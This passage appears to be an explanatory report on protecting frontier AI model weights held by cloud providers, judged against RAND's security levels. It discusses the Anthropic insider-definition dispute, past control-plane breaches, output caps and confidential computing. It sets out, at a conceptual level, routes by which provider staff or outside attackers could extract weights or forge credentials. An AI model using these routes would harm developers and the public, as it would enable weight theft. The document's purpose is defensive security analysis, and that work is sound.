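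Leaks of this kind endanger keys more than weights. An attacker who could read a neighbor's memory at 1,000 bytes per second (an illustrative rate) would need about 32 years to copy a terabyte of weights. Reading a 32-byte data key would take a fraction of a second, although finding it in memory could take much longer. To use the key, the attacker would also need the encrypted file. A login or access token, however, may be just as small and give direct access to the weights.

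The machines most at risk are therefore the small, cheap servers that run a developer's sign-in system, deployment tools, outgoing gateway or key manager. The GPU servers are at less risk because they probably don't share hardware with other customers. RAND's rule covers the small servers too, because they hold information critical to the security of the weights. A developer that pays for dedicated GPU servers but runs its deployment system on an ordinary virtual server doesn't meet the requirement.

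A flaw in the hypervisor could give an attacker control of everything on the machine, which would be worse than a slow leak. AWS's *Host and Instance Features* describes memory and processor isolation on its shared machines and calls the service highly secure. But SL3 has to withstand attackers with *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's maker. RAND reports that a single zero-day sells for $10,000 to $2.5 million, and an OC3 operation has up to $1 million to spend. A gang could afford many of these flaws, though perhaps not one in a major provider's hypervisor, and it would also have to get a server on the right machine.

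Dedicated hardware prevents other customers from carrying out these attacks because they cannot run code on the machine. RAND says the main theme of SL3 is reducing the number of ways an attacker can get in, and sharing a machine is one of the few that a customer can eliminate by paying more.

### Two readings of RAND's requirements

On a literal reading, weights in a standard commercial region fail SL3 no matter how the developer arranges its accounts, because RAND rejects "standard AWS". RAND also lists the network and the machines as separate items, so dedicated machines alone can't satisfy both.

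Many GovCloud designs would also fail the rule on dedicated devices if it were applied literally and consistently. The rule covers *all* devices that store weights, and Amazon's storage service and network disks are shared. To comply, a developer would have to keep the weights on disks inside its own dedicated servers, or argue that a shared device holding only encrypted data doesn't store the weights. That argument is reasonable with client-side encryption on dedicated machines, but accepting it means interpreting the rule by its purpose rather than literally.

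On a purposive reading, meeting either rule depends on achieving its purpose. RAND's acceptance of slightly different means to the same goal supports this reading, and GovCloud is only an example of a dedicated network. Microsoft sells a comparable separate cloud for the US government, while Google mainly adds software controls to its ordinary regions, so requiring a separate government cloud would treat Microsoft's and Google's customers differently.

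RAND doesn't explain what the dedicated network should achieve. These are the likeliest purposes:

| Possible purpose | Can a design in a standard region achieve it? |
|---|---|
| Keep strangers' programs off the machines | Yes, with dedicated machines; GovCloud alone doesn't |
| Keep the company's ordinary logins away from the weights | Largely, with a separate organization and sign-in system |
| Keep outsiders away from the traffic | Partly, with a closed virtual network and private endpoints, but the cables and switches are still shared |
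| Contain a break-in to the provider's login and permission systems | No |
| Restrict which of the provider's staff have access | Not in the way GovCloud does |

The purposive reading depends mostly on whether an SL3 attacker can break into the provider's login and permission systems. RAND writes that usually only very advanced actors directly attack the foundations of an access control system. If so, GovCloud's separate systems matter mainly against state attackers, and a standard region with dedicated machines and a closed network could be enough for SL3. But RAND adds that attackers more often compromise the authority that issues credentials, which may take only ordinary methods such as stolen logins. GovCloud would limit the damage if that authority served only the standard partition. It would help less against a software flaw, because AWS probably runs much of the same software in both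 partitions.

Incident records could help decide between the literal and purposive readings. They would support the literal reading if they showed attackers using a provider's standard control plane to reach customers with dedicated machines and closed networks, while the government partition stayed safe. The purposive reading is more convincing if serious flaws usually affect both partitions, or if criminal groups almost always get in through customers' own mistakes. Providers see far more of this evidence than their customers do.

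A developer can collect some evidence itself. SL3 already requires a well-funded test by an elite outside team that is given the system's design, its code and employee credentials. The developer could also give the team an ordinary account in the same region and ask it to try to reach the weights from there. A failed attempt would be limited evidence for the purposive reading for that design, because a customer can normally authorize attacks only on its own resources, not on the provider's shared systems.

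The requirement for dedicated machines warrants less flexibility than the network requirement. Providers sell dedicated machines in standard regions, and these machines prevent a known kind of leak, so a developer has little excuse for keeping readable weights or keys on a shared machine. The network requirement is harder to meet because of GovCloud's entry rules and limited public capacity, and a developer can build much of the same protection elsewhere. A developer that trains in a standard region can therefore make a reasonable case for SL3 on this point if it uses dedicated machines, a closed network and a separate organization, and encrypts the weights before they reach shared storage. It should state that the design departs from RAND's wording and that a breach of the provider's standard control plane would still expose the weights.

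## Access by the cloud provider itself

Dedicated machines keep other customers away from the weights, but the provider still owns those machines and runs the software beneath the customer's own. The provider's systems also enforce the customer's bucket policies, guardrails and key policies. These controls restrict anyone who needs those systems' permission, but not the people who can change the systems, so no account setting can keep the provider itself out.

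### How the provider's staff could reach the weights

Suppose a customer's policies let only the serving role read the weight file. The control plane checks these policies at every request, but an engineer who can change its code could make it skip the check. An engineer who can issue credentials could create a valid login for the serving role and pass the check without changing it. A technician with physical access to the server doesn't have to go through the control plane.

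| Provider employee | Possible route to the weights | Why the customer's settings don't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Data center technician | Attaches equipment to a server that is running the model | Nobody sends the control plane a request |
| Hypervisor or firmware engineer | Releases an update that copies a server's memory | The weights are already in plaintext there |
| Engineer on the login systems | Issues credentials for the serving role | The storage and key policies both allow that role |
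| Storage engineer | Changes the storage service so that it keeps decrypted data | The service has to decrypt the file to deliver it |
| Support employee | Resets an administrator's login | The new login has all the administrator's rights |

Providers have internal reviews, approvals and alarms to block these routes. Customers can also block some of them. Client-side encryption keeps plaintext away from the storage service, and an external key protects stored copies, but neither protects a server that is running the model. Customers also can't check the provider's safeguards from inside their own accounts, because the provider produces the logs they would use.

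A developer has even less control if the provider sells the model as part of its own service, as Amazon does with several developers' models on Bedrock. According to AWS's documentation, the Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts where these models run, and the developers can't access those accounts. This keeps users' prompts away from the developer, but it also means the developer doesn't write the account rules for that copy of its weights.

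### Two SL3 rules about outside parties

RAND's SL3 benchmark requires that "no third-party service has access to the weights", but it also allows weights on a suitable cloud network, so RAND can't have meant to exclude every cloud provider. Taken literally, the ban on third-party access would rule out ordinary cloud storage, which decrypts the file before delivering it.

A separate SL3 rule covers suppliers whose employees, code or services *could* access sensitive material, including the weights. The developer must validate that these suppliers' security is commensurate with its own. This rule would be pointless if SL3 excluded all such suppliers. The two rules are consistent if the ban on third-party access means that the developer may not grant an outside service permission to read the weights, while the supplier rule covers companies that could reach them anyway. On this reading, a developer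 can't give a monitoring company a role that reads the weights, but it can rent servers from a provider that passes the validation.

Passing would probably be hard, because the provider's staff would have to meet the same standards as the developer's own. For example, limiting the number of people who may copy the weights to 20 offers little protection if several hundred of the provider's engineers could copy them too. The developer needs to know how many of the provider's staff could reach these particular machines and what would stop them, which a general security certificate wouldn't show.

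At SL2, the developer only has to check that its suppliers' security meets the developer's requirements, and SL2's threat model leaves out insiders. Access by the provider's staff is therefore mainly an obstacle to SL3, and a developer that uses three providers has to validate all three.

### The argument that Anthropic misses its own commitment

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking a security commitment because of its cloud providers. The commitment was the ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The argument has five premises:

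1. Anthropic promised to make its ASL-3 models "highly protected" against most attackers, and its list of these attackers included "corporate espionage teams".
2. The promise covers such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because none of the policy's exclusions apply to them.
3. All three companies hold Claude's weights in ordinary data centers.
4. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the team would have virtually unlimited physical access to a machine with the weights on it.
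5. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.

If all five are true, Anthropic is not protected against a group that it promised to withstand.

Habryka inferred the third premise from the many AWS and Google Cloud regions where Claude was on sale and from Anthropic's newly announced deal with Microsoft. This evidence is indirect, since a provider can use machines in one region to answer requests from another. But the argument requires only one copy in a data center where the team could carry out the theft.

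For the fourth premise, he suggested that the team could alter access logs or redirect network traffic so that a new server started on a different machine. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings or access logs it could verify.

The fifth premise is the most important technically. Habryka pointed to a long history of attacks by people with physical access to hardware. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic described what data centers would need to protect a model from such attacks, and inferred that the company's current data centers fell short. The paper is some evidence of this but not proof, because a company may publish a design that some of its suppliers already follow.

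Habryka's argument doesn't depend on a theft being likely, because his complaint was that Anthropic had promised protection against a whole class of attackers, including those without a strong motive. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. He didn't consider Anthropic's arrangement especially reckless. Max Hodak, who debated him on Twitter, replied that the theft would be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had committed emissions fraud for a smaller potential gain.

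### Who counts as an insider

Much of the dispute concerned ASL-3's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders", whom a footnote defines by their access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic widened this exclusion on May 14, 2025, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 eight days after the change.

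The policy also excluded roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using zero-days. Habryka argued that this exclusion didn't cover Amazon and Google either, because people inside a data center wouldn't need zero-days. He added that if the two companies qualified on skill alone, far more than ten organizations would qualify too.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka's summary of a later message, Clinton said the May change addressed the concerns. The two answers are compatible, since a company can apply its protections everywhere without promising that they stop every employee of its cloud providers.

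Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, first said that the May change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He thought it natural to count people at other companies with authorized access as insiders, and cited a US government definition. Habryka replied that everyone he had consulted took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy expected 50 to 100.

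Karnofsky then explained that he had meant people with authorized access to the *weights*, and that he didn't know why the footnote referred to *systems* instead. This clarification matters because it brings most of the providers' staff back into scope:

| Who is a sophisticated insider? | A provider executive who can reach the machines but may not read the weights | Does ASL-3 cover a theft by this executive? |
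|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic staff with access to the systems (Habryka) | An outsider | Yes |
| Anyone with access to the systems, including at providers | A sophisticated insider | No |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights (Karnofsky's clarification) | Not a sophisticated insider | Yes |

Anthropic therefore has to be able to stop this executive under both Habryka's reading and Karnofsky's clarified one. Karnofsky's impression was that it could, though he said that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could. Public evidence doesn't settle the question, so the "probably" in Habryka's conclusion depends on how hard it would be to physically attack these machines.

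The size of the excluded group matters here too, as it does for the developer's own staff. If an attacker has an illustrative 0.1 percent chance per year of gaining any given person, the chance of gaining at least one is 5 to 10 percent for a group of 50 to 100 people and 86 to 95 percent for a group of 2,000 to 3,000. Not all of these people could complete a theft alone. Another commenter in the thread made the related point that criminal groups typically hack an insider and use that person's access, so a company that excludes many insiders may also be badly protected against the criminals it claims to stop.

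RAND's supplier rule applies to any company whose staff could reach the weights, whatever their title or authorization. RAND also mentions company employees only as an example of insider threats, so a developer that claims SL3 couldn't exclude the cloud provider's staff by defining insiders as its own employees.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Karnofsky said in the thread that he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Instead, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

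*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, acknowledges that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry:

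| Capability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry on weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Show that theft won't make individuals and relatively small teams significantly more dangerous |
| Replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | Security probably close to RAND's SL4 |
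| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Complete ambitious security research projects and log all critical development work | Security probably close to SL4, with restrictions on insiders up to the chief executive |

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the references to SL4 and to insiders as senior as the chief executive. But these are recommendations, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

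The first recommendation matches the view Karnofsky had expressed in the thread, where he was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups. A theft by an Amazon executive would matter under this standard only if it made terrorists or small groups more dangerous, for instance if the stolen copy leaked.

Developers of models that automate AI research would have to defend the weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime wouldn't need to defend their weights against each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, so they could join, and a member that uses their clouds could then leave them out of its threat model. But their membership wouldn't make the weights physically harder to take, so it wouldn't raise the weights' security level on RAND's scale.

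Neither the plans nor the recommendations in version 3.4 include the old list of attackers or explain whether a provider's staff count as insiders. Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 don't mention the question either. The wording that Habryka's charge relied on is therefore gone, but the technical question remains open. Anthropic now plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its security measures and how well they work. These reports could contain evidence about the cloud providers, though Anthropic may leave out details that would help an attacker.

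### How providers keep their own staff out

A provider can exclude its employees from customer data by contract, by procedure or by technical design.

| Exclusion | What holds an employee back | Who could still get in | What a customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual | The threat of dismissal, lawsuits and prosecution | Anyone willing to break the rules | The contract |
| Procedural | Approvals, logs and watchful colleagues | Colluding employees, or someone who can bypass the procedure | Logs and audit reports |
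| Technical | The system has no command that reads customer data | Someone who can alter the system or attack the hardware | Design documents and outside reviews |

Contracts deter the provider as a company, which has a business to lose, more than they deter an employee with a grudge who doesn't expect to be caught. A developer can therefore rely on contracts somewhat, but not much at SL3, which requires protection against disgruntled employees.

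Google Cloud and Microsoft sell procedural controls on their own staff's access to customer data. Google's Access Approval lets a customer require Google staff to get its consent before accessing its data, and a companion service logs such access. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox is similar. A developer that uses these tools becomes the second person in a two-person rule. However, both companies make exceptions, for example in emergencies, and an employee who bypasses the official support tools wouldn't trigger a request for consent.

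AWS makes the strongest technical claim. It says its Nitro System, the custom hardware and software beneath its virtual servers, has "zero operator access". As a commenter explained in the LessWrong thread, AWS says that even its most privileged staff have no way to read customers' data on these servers, including during maintenance. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found "no gaps" that would undermine AWS's claims. AWS has also written the promise into its service terms.

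The commenter concluded that a person who can enter the server room still can't necessarily read the data. Habryka agreed that nobody can walk up and take the weights, but thought that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract them from a typical rack. The two positions address different attacks. AWS's claim and NCC Group's review mainly concern the commands that the system offers its operators, which a team doesn't use when it opens the server and reads signals between its chips. Confidential computing is the usual proposal for protecting data in use from such a team.

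Nitro has to receive updates. A group of engineers who could approve and sign a malicious update could add the missing command, so the technical barrier still depends on the approval procedure. The server's design also does not prevent someone who controls AWS's login systems from using a valid identity to request the weight file from storage.

For a developer that wants to reach SL3, a system like Nitro is probably good enough against a single dishonest operator, the most likely insider at the provider because a lone employee needs no accomplices or orders. The developer should also use customer approval wherever the provider offers it and ask how many people can change the login systems or sign updates. A theft ordered by the provider's leadership is harder to stop because the leadership could direct several of these people at once. The developer has little protection against such a theft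 except contracts, criminal law and the risk of exposure, and should state this openly in its SL3 claim.

### When failures in the control plane crossed customer boundaries

Outsiders can also gain a provider's powers. In 2023, hackers linked to China stole a signing key from Microsoft. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the login system issues a *token*, a digitally signed statement of who they are. Other services trust any token with a valid signature, so a thief with the signing key can write tokens in other people's names without their passwords or hardware security keys.

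The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, investigated the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it years before the theft was discovered. A separate flaw made its email service accept tokens signed with this key for business and government accounts too. The hackers read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

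The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in, which it could do only because it paid for more detailed logs. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft never established how the hackers obtained the key.

The case shows that a customer's own login rules offer little protection once an attacker can sign tokens. The hackers took email, however, and the same key may not have opened cloud storage. RAND cites this theft along with ChaosDB, a flaw that researchers found in Azure's database service in 2021. The flaw let one customer obtain the keys to other customers' databases.

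*One Token to Rule Them All* (2025), by the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema, describes a flaw that more directly threatened the accounts that would hold model weights. Microsoft's services used a special kind of token to act on users' behalf when communicating with each other. An old interface to Entra ID, the directory that stores Azure customers' user accounts, didn't check which customer's directory such a token came from. Mollema could request a token in his own test directory and use it to act as any user in another customer's directory, including a global administrator.

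An attacker with a global administrator's powers could have given themselves access to a subscription holding model weights, however carefully its owner had written the access rules. Requesting and using the tokens left almost no trace in the victim's logs until the attacker changed something. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report and said it had found no evidence of abuse.

These cases bear on RAND's preference for a separate government cloud at SL3. The 2023 theft fits RAND's view that usually only very advanced attackers attack the foundations of an access control system. The 2025 flaw fits that view less well, because one researcher found it, and SL3 has to stop whole teams. Mollema thought the flaw probably didn't reach Microsoft's separate national clouds, which supports the literal reading of RAND's network rule, at least for Azure. One flaw at one provider is limited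 evidence about AWS, but a developer in a standard region shouldn't assume that only states can break the control plane.

### Where developers stand

Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to grade them. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She said a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, so she has better contacts than most outside observers. But she presented this as her own estimate, not public data, and it is now more than a year old.

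Some companies may not meet even SL2. Thiergart mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, whereas SL2 requires developers to store them only on servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for protecting research ideas. This agrees with Thiergart's estimate about the lower levels and is just as tentative.

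The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for models that reach its first warning levels for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These are targets, so they don't show which level Google has reached.

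Google also differs from Anthropic in owning the cloud that runs its models. No outside provider has access to the weights in Google's own data centers, which makes RAND's ban on third-party access easier to meet. Google still relies on technicians, hypervisor engineers and login specialists, but they are the developer's own insiders. It can screen them, watch them and redesign their tools, which a cloud customer can't do. But it loses the partial check that exists when the provider and the developer are separate companies with separate logs.

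Owning the cloud doesn't guarantee control over insiders. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 documents related to chip design. To claim SL3, Google would also have to apply the limit of 20 people to its cloud staff. Every engineer with access to a running machine would count towards the limit unless the machine's design prevented them from copying the weights.

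## What levels 4 and 5 require beyond standard cloud service

A cloud customer can meet most SL3 requirements by changing settings and renting better machines. SL4 has to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. Many of its requirements concern the room, cables and chips around the weights, which customers of a standard cloud region don't control. RAND suspects that isolated weight storage "is not feasible with standard service from cloud providers", though "a more boutique service" might achieve it. It also says that any cloud solution without at least a separate room for the developer's hardware "is not sufficiently secure".

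Because the first statement is only a suspicion, a provider could still show that its standard service isolates weights well enough. The room rule is more definite, and it excludes most of the dedicated machines that can satisfy SL3, since these normally stand in a hall among other customers' machines. A locked cage in the same hall would keep people away but wouldn't block radio signals, so it probably isn't a substitute.

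### What surrounds the weights at SL4

At SL4, RAND wants developers to keep weights only in *protected setups*. A protected setup is a single server or a group of machines, up to a whole data center, that is physically separate from the outside world except for a few defined connections. Machines inside a protected data center can exchange data freely, but limits apply to traffic that leaves the building, even to the developer's own offices.

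| SL4 rule | Likely purpose | Can a customer of a standard region arrange it? |
|---|---|---|
| No untrusted devices in the room, no view through windows, no thin shared walls | Prevents simple eavesdropping | No |
| Hardware that limits all output | Keeps theft slow even if an attacker controls the software | No |
| Outside connections only through simple, specialized hardware | Leaves no ordinary computer at the boundary to break into | No |
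| Guards and digital systems that stop one or two people from entering without further approval | Stops lone insiders and pairs | No, only the provider can |
| Logs that the hardware protects from editing | Preserves evidence even from administrators | Not with the ordinary logging service |
| At least 24 hours, for example, between proposing and applying a change to the interface code | Gives colleagues time to notice a malicious change | Yes |
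| Controls equivalent to FedRAMP High | Sets a broad baseline | Largely, in regions with that approval |

The room rule deals with the faint radio and electrical signals that computers give off. Governments use the name TEMPEST both for spying on these signals and for defending against it. SL4 has to stop only the simplest of these attacks, so it doesn't require the shielded rooms that intelligence agencies use.

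FedRAMP High is one of the easier requirements for a cloud customer to meet. RAND asks for equivalent controls, not the certificate. GovCloud has FedRAMP High approval, but that approval does not provide a separate room or an output limit.

The rule on specialized hardware conflicts most directly with ordinary cloud service. RAND suggests chips with circuits built or configured for the single job of passing questions to the model and returning its answers. These chips couldn't run a program that an attacker uploaded. A standard cloud's control plane can start servers, attach disks and copy disk images, which requires a connection into the machines that carries far more than questions and answers.

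Removing this connection would also remove most of what makes an account useful, such as the ability to add a server from a web page or restore a backup from a shared storage service. Accounts and access rules could still organize systems outside the protected setup, but they would no longer form the boundary around the weights.

### How much a slow cable lets out

RAND suggests limiting a setup's total output to, for example, 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. The limit should be physical, such as a cable that can't carry more data. For the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples:

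0.05 × 1,000 GB = 50 GB a year

50 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 12.7 kilobits a second

12.7 kilobits ÷ 32 bits per token ≈ 400 tokens a second

This rate is slower than a mid-1990s dial-up modem. The calculation assumes four bytes (32 bits) per token, roughly the size of a token as English text. If the setup sent only each token's number in the model's vocabulary, which takes about two bytes, it could send about 800 tokens a second.

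The 5 percent limit at SL4 covers every connection, including the one that carries answers to paying users. A developer at SL4 also has to observe the 1 percent limit that RAND suggests at SL3, which covers only researchers who run their own code on the weights.

At an illustrative rate of 50 tokens a second per user, 400 tokens a second is enough for eight users at a time, which might suit a small research group. A popular public service that produces a million tokens a second would need 2,500 times the output that one capped setup allows.

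Whether such a service is possible at SL4 depends on whether the cap applies to each setup or to all of them together. RAND allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights, and describes the cap as a limit on the connections between "the protected setup" and the outside world. This suggests but doesn't establish that each setup has its own cap. The table below shows how quickly an attacker who controls every setup could copy the model if the caps are separate. The last column uses the discounted size of 100 gigabytes, since a thief may not need the full file.

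| Setups with their own cap | Total output per year | Tokens per second | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 GB | 400 | 20 years | 2 years |
| 20 | 1 TB | 8,000 | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 2,500 | 125 TB | 1 million | 3 days | 7 hours |

A developer can't run a popular public service at SL4 under a single cap for everything. Giving each setup its own cap makes such a service possible, but hardly slows down an attacker who breaks into all the setups at once and takes a different part of the file from each. This is a realistic danger if the setups all run the same software with the same flaw.

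A separate cap for each setup also makes the total depend on where the developer draws the boundaries. A data center with 100 servers may send out 50 gigabytes a year if it counts as one setup, but 5 terabytes if each server counts as a separate setup. The safer rule is one shared cap for all setups that a single attack could compromise. A cautious developer would also calculate the 5 percent from the discounted size, which cuts the output of the one-terabyte model to about 40 tokens a second.

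*SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests reducing the data that crosses the boundary by first removing a model's hidden reasoning from its answers, or by sending out summaries instead of full results. These measures would help a company that uses its model mainly for internal research, but they wouldn't close a 2,500-fold gap for a public service.

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the useful output. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes frontier weights as hundreds of gigabytes or more. A 200-gigabyte model would be capped at about 80 tokens of output a second, and shrinking the model would lower the cap.

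The cable would also be too slow to move a new model from the training site to a serving site, because the transfer would take 20 years. RAND's limit covers only "continuous" output, so it does not rule out an approved one-time copy by another route. The developer would have to guard that route separately.

### How confidential computing works

An output cap slows theft of the weights, but anyone who controls the serving machine can still read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step for protecting weights, though they disagreed about much else at SL4.

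The technology relies on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area that the hardware separates from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines Intel processors with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. A developer could use such a system to load weights as follows:

1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never has.
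2. The processor measures the software as it loads. The measurement is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU issues its own signed report.
4. The developer's key manager checks both reports against a list of approved software and hardware. It releases the key to the weights only if they match.
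5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. If the model needs several GPUs, the hardware encrypts the links between them too.

Steps 2 to 4 are called *attestation*. An ordinary key policy checks only the caller's role. With attestation, the caller must also be running approved software on genuine hardware.

Confidential computing is therefore a better candidate for an independent security layer than accounts or ordinary key policies, provided the developer runs the key manager outside the provider's control plane. An attacker who forges a login still can't read the protected memory, and if the hardware protection fails, the permission checks still apply. But a genuine fingerprint doesn't show that the software is safe. An approved serving program will pass every check even if it has a flaw that lets outsiders copy the weights.

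### Current chips against RAND's conditions

For confidential computing at SL4, RAND sets three conditions:

- The protected environment resists physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in that environment and never leaves it.
- Only audited, signed code runs there, and it outputs nothing except the model's response.

Current products don't meet the first condition. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from the latest Intel and AMD trusted execution environments using a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays a description of the attack as cheap, simple and complete within three minutes. The attack also requires control of the machine's operating system, which is harder for an intruder to get than for somebody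 who already operates the machine.

SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that TEE.fail also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs because they depend on the processor's protected environment. An attacker with forged attestation reports could get a key manager to release the key to the weights.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, to the same design choice. The processors encrypt identical data at the same memory address in the same way each time, so patterns remain visible. Fixing this requires hardware changes. The TEE.fail researchers recommend software countermeasures, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that these are likely to be expensive. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

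The manufacturers never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail didn't change its position that these attacks are out of scope, and AMD said it had no plans to provide mitigations. A few months earlier, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had argued for expanding the scope to include physical access. The products may work as promised, but RAND's condition requires more than the manufacturers promise.

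Guards can compensate for part of this weakness. *TEE Anchor* points out that closely guarded data centers are harder to attack because someone has to install the device on the machine. This helps against outsiders, but less against the provider's technicians, who are already inside. The developer also has to make sure that its key manager accepts reports only from machines in its guarded rooms. If it accepts reports from any genuine chip, an attacker could tamper with a machine elsewhere and use it to request the key.

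Attacks on attestation don't always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with AMD's current type of protected environment. An attacker with this secret could pass off a vulnerable machine as an updated one. The finding covers only that generation, so a developer can reduce the risk by refusing attestation reports from those chips.

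Meeting the second condition depends largely on the developer. In the five steps above, a key manager outside the protected environment sends in the key, which breaks RAND's rule. A stricter design would send the weights through an encrypted channel once and then have the machine encrypt them again with its own key. Each machine would need its own encrypted copy, and a replacement machine couldn't read the old one's copy. This would make operations harder, but it wouldn't require a new kind of chip.

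Current products only partly meet the third condition. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* explains that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on the processor's protected environment instead of the GPU's own controls. The chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks the weights. The standard mentions two possible solutions. The GPU could check that operations run in an approved order, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does, or the developer could merge operations into larger blocks and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination.

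RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict SL4 review because they rely on so many outside components. A developer would have to secure these platforms with great effort or write its own replacement. SL4 also requires a hardware audit, and RAND names GPUs and network cards as particularly large gaps.

RAND's "when available" wording gives developers less reason to go without confidential computing than it did in 2024, because they can now buy versions that encrypt traffic between GPUs. A developer that claims SL4 should use confidential computing, but it can't rely on current chips to stop someone who can open the server.

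### What could count as a boutique service

RAND doesn't define a boutique service, but its SL4 rules suggest what a contract with a provider would need to include:

- a locked room, or an entire building, for the developer's machines only
- a slow cable and a boundary device that the developer can inspect, and that the provider can't replace without its approval
- no remote command with which the provider can copy, update or reconfigure the machines inside
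- control over who enters for repairs and what leaves with them, including old disks and memory modules
- evidence that the provider's controls match FedRAMP High

Repairs are the hardest item to reconcile with cloud service. The SL4 benchmark bars third parties from ever accessing the weights or the protected setup. The reading that lets a cloud provider pass a similar rule at SL3 fails here, because a technician who enters the room has access to the setup even without a login. The developer's own staff would therefore have to maintain the machines, though the provider could still supply the building, power, cooling and outer ring of guards.

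This arrangement resembles *colocation*, in which a company rents space in a data center for its own hardware. It is a plausible route to SL4. Colocation providers already take part in the technical work of the SL5 Task Force, the group behind *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. A developer that rents a whole data center for training already has part of this arrangement, since it shares the building with no other customers.

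Another option is an *air-gapped* cloud, which has no network connection to the outside. Google sells a version of its cloud that can run at a customer's site without a connection to Google or the internet. Amazon also runs isolated regions for Secret and Top Secret work, though these serve only the government.

An air gap solves one of the main problems with standard service by removing the provider's remote control plane, but it doesn't solve the others by itself. If the provider's staff operate the machines on site, the developer still has to deal with the rule on third parties. If the model is to answer questions from outside, it needs a connection with the output cap and the specialized hardware. An air-gapped product is therefore a reasonable starting point for a boutique service, but the developer has to check the remaining requirements individually.

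### RAND's two ways to store weights at SL5

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that developers would likely need help from the national security community to reach it. RAND didn't think off-the-shelf products were enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. SL5 requires every copy of the weights to be in one of two kinds of storage.

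The first is a completely isolated network. RAND expects training to happen there, along with research that needs direct access to the weights. Data should rarely leave the network, and only after strict review and approval by several people. Staff would carry it out on encrypted media that are easy to destroy and have a capacity of at most 1% of the model's size (10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model). Total transfers out may not exceed 50 gigabytes per month.

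That monthly limit isn't very strict on its own:

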